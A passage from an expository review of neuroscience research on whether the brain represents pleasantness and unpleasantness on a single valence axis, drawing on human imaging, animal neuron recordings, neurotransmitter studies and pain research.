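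Repeated odours could also have distorted the comparison. Each odour came up about 27 times. If the same odour appeared in both the training and the test trials, the decoder could have succeeded within a pole partly by matching patterns to familiar odours. It could not do this when tested on the opposite pole, because all the odours there were new to it. This matters most for the piriform cortex, where one would expect patterns to differ between odours regardless of pleasantness.

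The decoder was also non-linear, unlike the one in the example. When a pattern is far from everything in such a decoder's training set, the predicted score drifts back towards the middle of the training scores. Even on a true valence axis, extremely unpleasant odours lie farther from the pleasant ones than mildly unpleasant odours do, so this drift could give them higher predicted scores than the mild ones and mimic a salience code. Using a linear decoder would rule out this explanation.

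### Chilli and chocolate

In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied many more people. During 14.5-minute scans, they delivered either capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, or liquid chocolate into the mouths of 58 participants. The participants continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Seven of the 48 candidate regions had activity patterns that predicted the ratings for both pain and pleasure. These included the amygdala, the lower front part of the insula, the back of the OFC and part of the vmPFC.

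The researchers used these seven regions together to build one model that predicted affective intensity (salience) and another that predicted valence. They first balanced the data, since people found the capsaicin more unpleasant than they found the chocolate pleasant. Within each participant, the intensity model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.25 on average, and the valence model's at 0.11. In a new group of 62 people, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.10. The two models relied on largely separate voxels, with those in the insula mostly predicting intensity and those in the vmPFC mostly predicting valence.

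Lee and colleagues trained the valence model on both poles together, so it has not been put through the cross-pole test. It predicted ratings within the capsaicin scans (0.12) and within the chocolate scans (0.08), but a model trained on both poles can do this whether the brain uses a single axis or two separate codes. In the three-voxel example with separate codes, subtracting the third voxel from the second gives +3, +1, −1 and −3, which are exactly the right values. The explanation may be even simpler, because participants received plain water for much of each scan. A model that only detected whether the mouth held chocolate, water or capsaicin would predict the ratings within each scan fairly well, without detecting how good the chocolate was.

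The separate voxels are better evidence that valence has a signal of its own. If the brain had only a code for pleasure and a code for pain, the valence model would subtract one from the other and the intensity model would add them, so both would rely on the same voxels. Lee and colleagues found little overlap. However, their maps show only voxels that passed a significance threshold, so a voxel that passed for one model and narrowly missed for the other would seem to belong to only one. The researchers had also trained models on pain alone and pleasure alone to choose their seven regions. Applying the pain models to the chocolate scans would test bipolarity directly.

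### Money, food and shocks

The best evidence for a valence axis in the OFC comes from a study that used money. In *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain*, Kahnt, Park and colleagues (2014) scanned people as they predicted good and bad outcomes that their responses could not change. The OFC patterns that coded the value of good outcomes were similar to those that coded the value of bad ones, which the researchers describe as "a common neural scale". In the formula, this means *b* pointed roughly opposite to *a*.

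Kahnt also worked on the odour study, in which the researchers note the conflict and suggest that the prefrontal cortex may code odours in its own way. Another possible explanation is that gains and losses of money already lie on a number line and people are used to subtracting one from the other, whereas few people have had to work out how much of a pleasant smell offsets an unpleasant one. The participants in the money study were also anticipating an outcome, while those in the odour study were experiencing one, so the brain might represent good and bad on a single scale when it predicts them but separately when it experiences them.

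Other studies of anticipation support a two-ended signal in the OFC. In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (Zhang, Fanning and colleagues, 2017), 18 people saw shapes that warned of monetary gains, monetary losses, pleasant faces or electric shocks. Average activity in the OFC and vmPFC rose with how pleasant people found the prospect and did not significantly follow salience. Activity in the front of the insula followed salience, and activity in the ventral striatum followed both. A study described in *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* found much the same division when people chose whether to eat foods they liked or disliked. But both studies fitted a line through the whole range of ratings, and that line would slope upwards even if activity had only two levels, a lower one for all bad prospects and a higher one for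 all good ones.

Other results count against a single code with pleasant and unpleasant at opposite ends. Metereau and Dreher (2014), in *The medial orbitofrontal cortex encodes a general unsigned value signal*, report that the inner OFC registers the size of a prospect but not whether it is good or bad. In *Neural Mechanisms of the Transformation from Objective Value to Subjective Utility*, vmPFC activity did not fall significantly as monetary losses got worse, and the researchers found no other part of the brain where it did. *Additive Effects of Monetary Loss and Positive Emotion in the Human Brain* reports that losing money and feeling a positive emotion activated the same regions, with largely independent effects. If those regions carried one two-ended signal, the two should have pushed activity in opposite directions. Studies of anticipated money have produced results on both sides,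 so the difference between anticipating an outcome and experiencing it cannot fully explain the disagreement.

The evidence for a valence signal in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, is more consistent. Kahnt and colleagues found a value signal in its upper part and a salience signal in its lower part, and Zhang and colleagues also found a value signal in the parietal cortex. In *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*, Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020) found that activity rose linearly with valence only in this region. Their 26 participants viewed faces, scenes and sentences that were positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. Positivity usually falls as negativity rises, but the ambiguous items had both a positive and a negative side, so the researchers could separate the two effects.

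Mattek and colleagues analysed the same scans twice, first for valence and arousal and then for positivity and negativity. The first analysis found 33 voxels for linear valence, all in the right superior parietal lobule, and 733 for arousal. The second found 420 for negativity and 225 for positivity. The two analyses identified almost entirely different regions, so using only one would have missed about half of the results. Mattek and colleagues point out that other studies link this part of the parietal cortex to number lines and to judgements of physical and social distance. It may therefore represent valence as another magnitude, which a person could judge without feeling anything.

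### The amygdala

Mattek and colleagues' first analysis suggested that the amygdala responds to arousal, and their second suggested that it responds to negativity. Both were right, because activity followed negativity towards the outer side of the amygdala and arousal nearer the top and the middle.

Tiedemann, Alink and colleagues (2020), in *Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat*, found a code that seems to cover the whole range from bad to good. Thirty hungry people rated 70 pictures of food on an eight-point scale. The closer two ratings were, the more similar the activity patterns in the amygdala, although its average activity did not follow the ratings. About two weeks later, the researchers used these patterns to predict how willing participants were to eat each food, including foods not in the first set, so the patterns carry some information about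 real preferences. But the researchers did not train on liked foods and test on disliked ones, and a test over the whole range can succeed even if the brain only sorts foods into liked and disliked. Participants also disliked fewer than a quarter of the foods, and a food one would rather not eat is only mildly unpleasant.

A later study, *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* (Bo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), found almost the reverse. The researchers showed 20 people 60 pictures, ranging from erotic couples to mutilated bodies, and chose the pleasant and unpleasant ones to be about equally arousing. Average activity in the core of the amygdala predicted the pictures' valence with a correlation of 0.157. A model that used the full pattern of activity reached 0.164, which was not significantly better. In the core, 98.8% of voxels responded more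 to unpleasant pictures than to pleasant ones. The pattern model predicted valence significantly better than average activity only when the researchers included the area around the amygdala, which contained most of the voxels that responded more to pleasant pictures.

The two studies may disagree because they looked for patterns differently. Bo and colleagues trained their model on 19 people and tested it on the twentieth, which works only for patterns laid out in much the same way in everyone. Tiedemann and colleagues, like Sagar and colleagues, compared patterns within each person, so they could detect arrangements that differ from person to person.

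The preference for unpleasant pictures also does not show that the core of the amygdala has a valence axis. Suppose a voxel's activity is 0 for a neutral picture, 1 for a pleasant one and 3 for an unpleasant one. It responds to both kinds of emotional picture, but a line fitted from unpleasant to pleasant slopes downwards, so Bo and colleagues would count it as preferring unpleasant pictures. This pattern would also fit Lindquist and colleagues' finding that the amygdala responds to both kinds but favours the unpleasant. Of these amygdala studies, only the one on smells tested responses between the two extremes, and it found no sign of an axis.

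### The OFC's response to pictures and tastes

Chikazoe and colleagues' 2014 result also came from the whole range of valence, so the match they found between OFC patterns and valence would appear even if the OFC only sorted items into good and bad. Sagar and colleagues' study of smells shows that this is a real risk. In a similar analysis, the OFC had the clearest valence code of their four regions, but it then failed the test between the poles.

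Lindquist and colleagues raise a different worry, that valence and arousal are related in the picture collection Chikazoe and colleagues used. But arousal alone is unlikely to explain the result, because it would make the patterns for very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures alike, and Chikazoe and colleagues found that those patterns differed the most.

Results from three people smelling odours cannot overturn a finding about pictures and tastes, and the money study gives some reason to expect that the OFC would pass the test with other material. Chikazoe and colleagues' data may settle the matter. Researchers could train a decoder to rank the pleasant pictures by how pleasant they are, then apply it to the unpleasant pictures, and then to the bitter and salty liquids. If it failed, the supramodality claim would still hold in a weaker form. The OFC could still have a common way of marking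 a sunset and a sweet drink as good and a funeral and a bitter drink as bad, without placing all four on a single scale.

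## Separate brain cells for good and bad

When a brain region responds to both pleasant and unpleasant things, as many did in Lindquist and colleagues' survey, it may contain cells that respond to both, or two kinds of cell, one for each, packed closely together. Researchers can't easily distinguish these possibilities with a scanner, but they can with electrodes, which record individual neurons. They can rarely use electrodes in people, so most of the evidence comes from monkeys and mice. These animals can't describe their feelings, so researchers have to infer from their behaviour how good or bad something is to them.

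### Monkeys learning what pictures predict

Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006), in *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, recorded from cells in the amygdala while two monkeys learned what abstract pictures predicted. Each picture appeared briefly, and after a short gap the monkey received a drink, an unpleasant puff of air in the face or nothing, depending on the picture. The monkeys soon learned to lick the spout before a drink and close their eyes before a puff. The researchers then swapped the outcomes without warning, so that the picture that had predicted a drink now predicted a puff, and vice versa. The swap should change the response of a cell that tracks a picture's value, but not of one that responds to its shape or colour.

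Of the 196 cells, 100 changed their activity with the picture's value. Sixty-one fired more when a picture predicted a drink, and 39 fired more when the same picture predicted a puff. On average, the cells' activity changed within two trials of the monkeys' change in behaviour. The two kinds of cell were not clearly clustered.

The 61 cells' preference for good news applied to the pictures but often not to the outcomes. Thirty-four of them also fired when the air puff arrived, while only 23 fired when the drink did, so it would be a mistake to think of them as pleasure cells.

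The swap also doesn't show whether each cell has a two-ended code, because it compares good pictures with bad ones without showing how the cell responds to neutral ones. Suppose one cell fires 30 times a second for a good picture, 20 for a neutral one and 10 for a bad one, and another fires at 10, 20 and 30. Both cells carry the same information, so either alone would give a valence axis. But the first cell might instead fire at 30, 10 and 10, and the second at 10, 10 and 30. The first would then fire the same for neutral and bad pictures, and the second the same for good and neutral ones, so the brain would need both to cover the whole range.

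*The Orbitofrontal Cortex Underlies Consolidation of Pavlovian Anticipatory Arousal Responses* describes how Morrison and Salzman (2009) recorded from the OFC in a similar task with three outcomes: a large drink, a small drink and a puff of air. Using three outcomes helps to separate valence from salience, because a valence cell's response to the small drink should fall between its responses to the other two, while a salience cell may well respond least to the small drink. Some OFC cells encoded both the pictures that predicted drinks and those that predicted puffs. Others responded to the pictures and to all three outcomes. Information about good and bad therefore reaches the same OFC neurons, which both a two-ended code and a salience code would require.

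### Mouse cells sorted by where they project

Kay Tye's group has studied many more cells in the mouse's basolateral amygdala, the part that receives most of the amygdala's sensory input. For *Divergent routing of positive and negative information from the amygdala* (Beyeler, Namburi and colleagues, 2016), the group taught mice that one tone predicted sugar water and another predicted bitter quinine. Both outcomes were liquids in the mouth, so they were more alike than a drink and a puff of air.

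Half of the 1,626 neurons responded to at least one tone. Twenty-eight per cent responded only to the sugar tone, 9% only to the quinine tone and 13% to both in the same direction, as a salience cell would. Fewer than 1% increased their firing for one tone and decreased it for the other.

This is some evidence against mirror-image cells, which should respond in opposite directions. It is not conclusive, because a cell counted as responding to a tone only if it passed a strict statistical test. A cell that fired much more for sugar and slightly less for quinine would count as responding only to sugar. A decrease is also hard to detect in a neuron that is nearly silent at rest, though almost half of the responses were decreases, so many of the cells fired enough at rest for a decrease to show.

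The surplus of sugar cells may not mean that the amygdala is biased towards good things. The mice licked after the sugar tone and held back after the quinine tone, so some cells may have been tracking the decision to lick. The group later looked at sessions in which mice drank quinine by mistake at least five times (*Organization of Valence-Encoding and Projection-Defined Neurons in the Basolateral Amygdala*, Beyeler, Chang and colleagues, 2018). In those sessions, the cells' average responses to sugar and quinine were about the same.

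Tye's group thinks a cell's role depends partly on where it sends its signals. *A circuit mechanism for differentiating positive and negative associations* (Namburi, Beyeler and colleagues, 2015) compared basolateral cells that project to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, with those that project to the central amygdala, which helps produce fearful behaviour. The researchers injected fluorescent beads into one target or the other, and the beads travelled back along the nerve fibres and labelled the cells that project there. After the mice learned to associate a tone with a foot shock or with sugar, the researchers measured the strength of the connections onto the labelled cells in brain slices.

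Learning to fear the tone strengthened the connections onto cells that project to the central amygdala and weakened those onto cells that project to the accumbens. Learning that the tone predicted sugar did the reverse. Control mice that received the same tones and shocks, or tones and sugar, at unrelated times did not show these changes.

The researchers then used viruses to make the cells produce light-sensitive proteins, which let them switch the cells on or off with light through an optical fibre. Mice poked their noses into a port to switch on their own accumbens-projecting cells. They avoided the side of a box where light switched on the cells that project to the central amygdala. Silencing this second group during the shocks made the mice learn less fear, and silencing it while they drank sugar made them learn to seek the sugar more. Namburi and colleagues report significant effects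 of silencing only for the cells that project to the central amygdala.

These experiments show that the cells can drive approach or avoidance, but not what they normally signal. Beyeler and colleagues' 2016 recordings test that better. Cells projecting to the accumbens were more likely than basolateral cells in general to be excited by the sugar tone, and cells projecting to the central amygdala were more likely to be excited by the quinine tone. But responses varied a lot within each group. Cells projecting to the ventral hippocampus did not favour either tone, although stimulating their fibres there makes mice more anxious.

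*State- and Circuit-Dependent Opponent Processing of Fear* reports that, in rats, a single aversive event such as a shock can recruit both groups of cells. Those that project to the central amygdala promote fear learning, while those that project to the accumbens limit how much fear the rat learns. It is therefore hard to describe the accumbens-projecting cells as simply cells for good things.

Kim and colleagues (2016), whose work Beyeler and colleagues discuss in their 2018 paper, instead sorted the cells by the genes they express. Cells that express one gene lie towards the front of the basolateral amygdala, and stimulating them makes mice freeze. Cells that express another lie towards the back, and mice will work to have them stimulated. On this account, the cells for good and bad occupy separate areas. Beyeler and colleagues mapped their recordings and found both kinds of cell throughout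 the basolateral amygdala, although cells excited by the quinine tone were more common near the top and cells excited by the sugar tone near the bottom. They suggest that the findings differ partly because Kim and colleagues identified active cells by a gene that switches on after a neuron has been firing, which misses cells that respond by firing less.

### Reading two populations as one axis

Even if good and bad had separate cells, the brain could still have a single valence axis. Let *P* be the activity of the cells for good and *N* the activity of the cells for bad. A neuron excited by *P* and inhibited by *N* will respond to the difference, *P* − *N*, which is valence. A neuron excited by both will respond to the sum, *P* + *N*, which is salience. In mice, the cells that project out of the basolateral amygdala are all excitatory, so the cells for bad would have to excite an inhibitory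 neuron, which would then inhibit the target neuron, to produce the difference.

| Event | *P* | *N* | *P* − *N* | *P* + *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting in a waiting room | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A swim | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| A stubbed toe | 1 | 8 | −7 | 9 |
| A swim with a painful knee | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

The difference is zero for both the painful swim in the last row and the dull wait. A neuron that responds to the sum easily distinguishes these two, but it responds equally to a pleasant swim and a stubbed toe. A brain with both neurons can recover both *P* and *N*. Adding the difference to the sum and halving the result gives *P*, which for the painful swim is (16 + 0)/2 = 8. Subtracting the difference from the sum and halving the result gives *N*.

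"Separate codes for good and bad" and "one code for valence and another for salience" can therefore describe the same information. Researchers cannot choose between them just by finding separate cells, because the choice depends on which quantity the rest of the brain uses.

Namburi and colleagues' silencing experiment is some evidence that the circuits that control learning subtract *N* from *P*. Silencing *N* cells raises *P* − *N*, which would explain why the mice learned less fear and sought sugar more. If the circuits used *P* + *N*, silencing *N* cells should not have improved learning about sugar. The experiment on rats also fits subtraction, since *P* cells reduced fear there. The subtraction may begin inside the amygdala, because Beyeler and colleagues reported in 2018 that cells projecting to the central amygdala suppress more of their neighbours than the other groups do.

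Some neurons also have activity that looks like the result of subtracting bad from good. When one odour predicts both a reward and a punishment, dopamine neurons in mice respond to the combined value of the two, at least when rewards are scarce. This is good evidence that some circuits compute a net value for learning, but it doesn't show whether an animal that gets a reward and a punishment together has one net feeling or two feelings at once.

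### Patterns across whole populations

Sorting cells into *P* and *N* discards much of what they encode, so many researchers now analyse the whole population. If they record 200 cells, the response to each event is a point in a space with 200 dimensions, one for each cell's firing rate. The population has an abstract valence code if some direction in that space separates good events from bad ones whatever else differs between them. Such a direction can exist even if no single cell encodes valence cleanly.

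In *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala*, Zhang and Li (2018) followed these patterns as mice learned. The response to a cue came to resemble the response to the reward or punishment it predicted. When the researchers reversed the outcomes, the cue's pattern moved to the cells that represented the opposite valence, and this shift predicted when the mouse would change its behaviour. A cue's meaning therefore depends on which cells it activates, which learning can change.

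Work on monkeys suggests that the amygdala does not always combine a reward's probability and size into a single value. In *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes*, one cue indicated how likely a reward was and the next indicated how large it would be. The population of amygdala neurons first encoded probability, in a similar way for two very different kinds of cue, and then switched mainly to magnitude. Expected value, which is probability multiplied by magnitude, did not significantly affect the population's activity patterns at the second cue. For example, a 50% chance of 0.4 ml of juice and a certainty of 0.2 ml have the same expected value, but the measured patterns would mostly reflect their different probabilities and amounts. All the outcomes were rewards, so the experiment can't show how the population relates good to bad.

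A picture's visual features can also be mistaken for its valence. Peter, Kim and DiCarlo (2026), in *An image computable characterization of the non conditioned linkage of visual drive*, built models that predicted amygdala responses from the images themselves. The models also predicted which images tended to drive sites that preferred positive valence and which tended to drive those that preferred negative valence. A researcher who shows monkeys or people a fixed set of pleasant and unpleasant pictures may therefore be partly decoding visual features. Paton and colleagues' reversal guards against this because the picture stays the same while its value changes.

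Some areas involved in emotional behaviour may lack an abstract valence code. Mohanta and Tye (2025), in *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, discuss recordings by Biane and colleagues from the ventral hippocampus, where cells encoded the identity and features of stimuli but had no general code for good and bad.

### Circuits that change their valence

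All of this assumes that a cell or circuit keeps its valence. Berridge (2019), in *Affective valence in the brain*, contrasts two possibilities, modules and modes. A module is a circuit whose activity always contributes to something good or always to something bad. A mode is a state of a circuit, and the same circuit can produce desire in one mode and fear in another.

The best-known evidence for modes comes from Reynolds and Berridge's experiments on the medial shell of the rat's nucleus accumbens. They injected tiny amounts of DNQX, a drug that blocks the effects of the excitatory transmitter glutamate. The drug makes rats eat much more when injected near the front of the shell and behave fearfully when injected near the back. *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens*, a later study, found that rats ate at least four times as much after an injection near the front as after an inactive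 injection.

*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes how the boundary between the two zones moved with the rat's surroundings. In a dark, quiet home cage, the eating zone spread into the back of the shell and the fear zone shrank to a thin strip at the very back. Under bright lights and loud rock music, the fear zone spread into the front half and the eating zone shrank to a strip at the very front. At sites in between, the same injection in the same rat could produce eating in the first setting and fear in the second. In the University of Michigan's *Changing stress levels can make brain flip from 'desire' to 'dread'*, Berridge says that desire and fear seem to share "a common kernel that can be flexibly used for either one".

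This rules out a fixed valence for each patch of tissue, but perhaps not for each cell. An injection reaches many neurons at once, so if a patch contains both desire cells and fear cells, the music could change which of them the drug releases without changing what any cell does. Recording from the same cells in both environments would help distinguish these explanations.

The accumbens also seems to have a less flexible system. Muscimol, which mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA, produces a similar gradient from eating at the front to fear at the back, but the boundary moves less when the surroundings change. *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens* found that muscimol also changed how much rats seemed to like or dislike a taste, judging by their reactions, while DNQX did not. DNQX's more flexible effect may therefore involve the urge to eat or flee more than how pleasant anything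 is.

### Dopamine and serotonin

The two ends of valence might instead correspond to two chemicals. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) proposed that dopamine signals when things go better than expected and serotonin signals when they go worse. A circuit that compared the two could then represent valence on a single axis. Some evidence from mice supports opposition between the two chemicals. *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin* (Cardozo Pinto and colleagues, 2024) found that rewards raised dopamine signalling and lowered serotonin signalling in the accumbens.

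But dopamine does not have a fixed valence. *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals* (2009) reports that unpleasant puffs of air inhibited only some of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys and excited others. A rise in dopamine can also accompany something good in one part of the brain and something bad in another. In *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum* (2026), Furuyama, Ono and colleagues measured dopamine while animals heard loud noise, which the researchers treat as innately unpleasant. Dopamine fell in the accumbens in every animal, although in some it first rose briefly. It increased in the tail of the striatum, a separate area further back.

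Recordings from people support the same conclusion. Batten and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional words evoke region- and valence-specific patterns of concurrent neuromodulator release*, measured dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline in the thalamus and anterior cingulate cortex of patients as they evaluated positive, negative and neutral words. The words' valence affected release, but the pattern depended on the brain area and hemisphere, and no transmitter simply represented one valence. This makes it unlikely that dopamine and serotonin are general signals for good and bad. But reading a word is a mild experience at most, so strong pleasure or pain could still follow a simpler pattern.

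### How the answer depends on resolution

In *Hierarchical Brain Systems Support Multiple Representations of Valence and Mixed Affect*, Man, Nohlen and colleagues (2017) argue that brain systems for good and bad can overlap at one level of resolution and be separate at another. They distinguish large brain networks, the circuits within them and the arrangement of neurons within a region. In *Multiple scales of valence processing in the brain*, Man and Cunningham (2019) continue this work by trying to reconcile psychologists' dimensions of valence and arousal with neuroscientists' circuits for reward and punishment.

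The waiting room and the swim show how this could happen. If *P* and *N* cells are mixed together, three measurements could give different results and all be correct. A scanner that measures the cells' combined activity will record something close to *P* + *N*, so the region will seem to track salience. Electrodes that record individual cells will show separate cells for good and bad. An electrode in a neuron that subtracts *N* from *P* will show a single valence axis.

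*A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, an analysis of many imaging studies, came to a similar view after largely failing to classify brain activity as positive or negative. It compares valence to loudness, which matters a lot to a listener even though the brain has no separate systems for loud and soft sounds. The comparison works for large regions but not for the amygdala's circuits, where a mouse can be made to approach or avoid depending on which cells are switched on.

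Resolution does not explain every disagreement between studies. Bo and colleagues found that almost every voxel in the core of the human amygdala responded more to unpleasant pictures, whereas Paton and colleagues found more cells that preferred pictures predicting something good than cells that preferred pictures predicting something bad. Averaging thousands of cells together could turn a small majority into a nearly uniform preference, but it should not reverse the direction. The reversal may come from the difference between species, or from the difference between seeing a photograph of a mutilated body and feeling a puff of air. It could also arise because a minority of very active cells can outweigh a less active majority.

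## Whether pain has a system of its own

If the brain represents valence on a single axis, pain should lie at one end and pleasure at the other. But pain has nerve endings and spinal pathways that play no part in the unpleasantness of a foul smell or a lost bet, so the brain might also process the unpleasantness of pain separately. That would count against the supramodality claim as well as the bipolarity claim, because the brain would encode the unpleasantness of a burn differently from that of a foul smell.

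### What pain and pleasure share

The best-known case that pain and pleasure share brain systems is a review by Siri Leknes and Irene Tracey (2008). In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, the philosopher Adam Shriver (2014) counts 16 brain regions that the review links to both pain and pleasure, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala, the front of the insula and the nucleus accumbens.

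Pain and pleasure also share chemistry. The brain makes its own opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine. Activating one type, the mu receptor, makes sweet tastes more pleasant and makes pain and bitter tastes less unpleasant. Naloxone, a drug that blocks these receptors, makes food and sex less pleasant and cancels the pain relief that pleasant activities provide.

Pain and pleasure weaken each other. Pleasant smells, music and food reduce pain, while animals in pain eat less of the foods they like, an effect that morphine reverses. Leknes and Tracey explain this with a model in which the brain suppresses pain when something else matters more for survival, and suppresses pleasure when there is danger. They conclude that the opioid and dopamine systems probably provide a common currency for choosing between avoiding pain and seeking pleasure.

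None of these findings shows that pain and pleasure share a code, since a region can respond to both because it has separate cells for each. Leknes and Tracey accept that this is true of the amygdala, the accumbens and the nearby pallidum, and they take it as support for two systems at the level of cells.

Pain and pleasure weaken each other, which is consistent with either a single valence axis or two systems that inhibit each other. Suppose a burn has a valence of −6 and a piece of music +2. On a single axis, a woman who feels both is at −4, so she reports that the burn bothers her less. With two systems, the music might reduce her pain from 6 to 4 while the burn reduces her enjoyment from 2 to 1. She would again report that the burn bothers her less, but she would still enjoy the music a little.

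A shared transmitter is even weaker evidence, because its effect depends on which cells receive it. *A diencephalic circuit in rats for opioid analgesia but not positive reinforcement* (Waung, Maanum and colleagues, 2022) reports the effects of activating mu opioid receptors in the lateral habenula, a small structure that signals aversive states. This seemed to relieve pain, but rats that were not in pain did not find it rewarding. An opioid can therefore make a bad state less bad without making a neutral state good, as one would expect if the habenula handled only the unpleasant half of valence. Activating another opioid receptor, kappa, reduces pain but also produces aversion.

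The reward of pain relief also seems to depend on cells that are not necessary for some other rewards. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* describes experiments in which researchers destroyed the neurons with mu receptors in the front part of rats' anterior cingulate cortex. The rats no longer came to prefer a place where they had received pain relief, but they still came to prefer one where they had received cocaine. Relief and other rewards could still share a code, since cocaine acts directly on the dopamine system and might bypass an earlier stage that relief shares with other rewards.

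### The sensation and the unpleasantness

Pain has a sensory side, which includes where it is, how strong it is and whether it burns or stabs. It also has an unpleasant side, which is how much it bothers the person, and only this side is valence. Shriver describes two partly separate pathways for them and points out that people given morphine often say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. Some patients say the same after surgeons cut part of the anterior cingulate cortex or the fibres connected to it.

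Rats show a similar split. *Modulation of the Negative Affective Dimension of Pain* describes an experiment by LaGraize and colleagues on rats with nerve injuries. A low dose of morphine did not change how hard the researchers had to press on a paw before the rat pulled it away, but it made the rats less inclined to avoid the place where their paws were pressed. Morphine injected directly into the anterior cingulate cortex had the same effect. Activity there may also be enough to cause aversion. In another experiment that Shriver cites, rats avoided a place where they had received an excitatory injection into this area, even though nothing painful had happened.

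The sensory side of pain therefore has its own machinery, which few people would dispute. It is harder to tell whether the unpleasantness of pain is also separate from other kinds of unpleasantness.

### Amygdala cells that make pain matter

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, looked for this unpleasantness in the basolateral amygdala of mice. They pricked one of each mouse's hind paws with a pin or touched it with very hot or cold liquid, and used a miniature microscope fixed to the animal's head to watch active neurons light up.

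About 24% of the active neurons responded to at least one of these painful stimuli. Many also responded to unpleasant things that did not cause this kind of pain, such as a bad smell, a bitter taste, a loud noise or a puff of air. But about 6% of all the neurons responded only to the painful heat, cold and pinpricks. Corder and colleagues suggest that these cells could add a "pain tag" to a more general signal that something is bad.

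Sugar water activated 18% of the neurons, and 7% of all neurons responded to both sugar and pain. The researchers describe the two groups as distinct, but the overlap is larger than the roughly 4% expected if the responses were independent (0.24 × 0.18). Some of the cells may respond to anything salient.

To find out what the pain-responsive cells do, Corder and colleagues genetically added an artificial receptor to neurons that had been active during pinpricks, then silenced those neurons with a drug that acts on the receptor. The mice still noticed painful stimuli and pulled their paws away at the same thresholds, but they spent less time attending to the paw or trying to escape. On a track with a painfully cold floor at one end and a painfully hot one at the other, they entered the painful zones more often and stayed longer.

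Silencing the cells did not make the mice less anxious, judging by how long they spent on the exposed arms of a raised maze. It also did not reduce how fast they licked sugar water or how strongly they came to prefer it to plain water. The paper's summary describes reward as unaltered, but silencing the cells made sugar more rewarding to mice that had never tasted it. Namburi and colleagues' silencing experiment had a similar result, and both fit the idea that some later stage subtracts bad from good. If so, the cells that make pain unpleasant are separate from those for reward, but the brain still compares their signals.

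The experiment also does not show that the pain-only cells make pain unpleasant. The researchers silenced cells that had responded to a pinprick, and many of these would have responded to other unpleasant things too. If silencing them also made mice mind bitter quinine less, the cells would look more like part of a general system for unpleasant things.

The cells' response to a touch can change, which suggests they track how bad the touch is more than what kind it is. After a nerve injury, mice react to a light touch as if it hurts. Corder and colleagues found that the share of pain-responsive cells activated by a light touch rose by 291% in injured mice but fell by 38% in uninjured ones. Silencing the cells that responded to light touch after the injury greatly reduced the mice's attempts to escape it, although they withdrew their paws just as quickly. Injured mice normally avoid a cold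 floor, but with these cells silenced they hardly avoided it.

Later work has traced where the amygdala sends this signal. *A nociceptive amygdala-striatal pathway for chronic pain aversion* (2024) reports that mice need the same cells to respond to brief pain and to lasting pain from nerve damage. A thesis from Corder's group, *Characterization of a Nociceptive Amygdala-Striatal Neural Circuit for Pain Affect*, reports that the cells send this information to the accumbens. But silencing the accumbens cells that respond to pain did not reduce pain behaviour, so other targets may matter more. One candidate is the anterior cingulate cortex, where *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2024) found neurons whose activity tracks pain behaviour and changes under morphine.

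*Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models* describes an experiment in which activating the amygdala's projections to the anterior cingulate cortex made pain less aversive and inhibiting them made it more aversive, so this route does not simply carry unpleasantness. Activating the amygdala's projections to the prefrontal cortex increased sensitivity to pain.

### People who do not mind pain

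The closest human parallel to Corder's mice is pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage to the insula. Patients report feeling pain when a doctor pricks or pinches them, but they show no sign of minding it. Corder and colleagues cite similar cases after damage to the basolateral amygdala.

In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, Nikola Grahek (2007) largely accepts these reports. On his reading, the patients have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness, which shows that the two can be separated in people as well as in rodents. If he is right, the brain adds the unpleasantness to an otherwise neutral sensation.

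Colin Klein (2015) disagrees in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows*. Patients with asymbolia also tend not to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain. Klein thinks these patients have stopped caring about their bodies in the way most people do. Their pain may then be the same as anyone else's, but without that concern it no longer moves them to act.

The condition is evidence about valence only if Grahek is closer to the truth, and even then we need to know how specific the loss is. If a patient who isn't bothered by a pinprick is still disgusted by rotten meat and upset by bad news, the damage has removed something specific to pain or bodily threats, whereas if nothing upsets her, it has removed something more general.

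### Shriver's argument that pleasure and pain differ in kind

Shriver thinks the evidence shows that pleasure and pain are "two wholly different types of experiences", not two ends of a scale. He first points out that damage to the anterior cingulate cortex or the insula can remove the unpleasantness of pain. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum or part of the brainstem increases signs of pleasure, and damage to the ventral pallidum can abolish pleasure. He therefore rejects the idea, which he attributes to the Epicureans, that pleasure is just the absence of pain.

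He is probably right about that, but separate systems do not rule out a single scale. A car's accelerator and brake are different parts, and either can fail while the other works, but both change the car's speed.

Shriver argues that bad experiences affect well-being more than good ones. In a study he cites, people recorded their feelings for 56 days. On days when outside raters judged that the good and bad events roughly balanced, the participants still reported more negative feeling than positive. He also cites an estimate that one unit of negative feeling offsets about 3.14 units of positive feeling, and he relies on Fredrickson and Losada's claim that people need 2.9 times as much positive feeling as negative to flourish. However, Brown, Sokal and Friedman showed in 2013 that the mathematical model behind the 2.9 figure was invalid.

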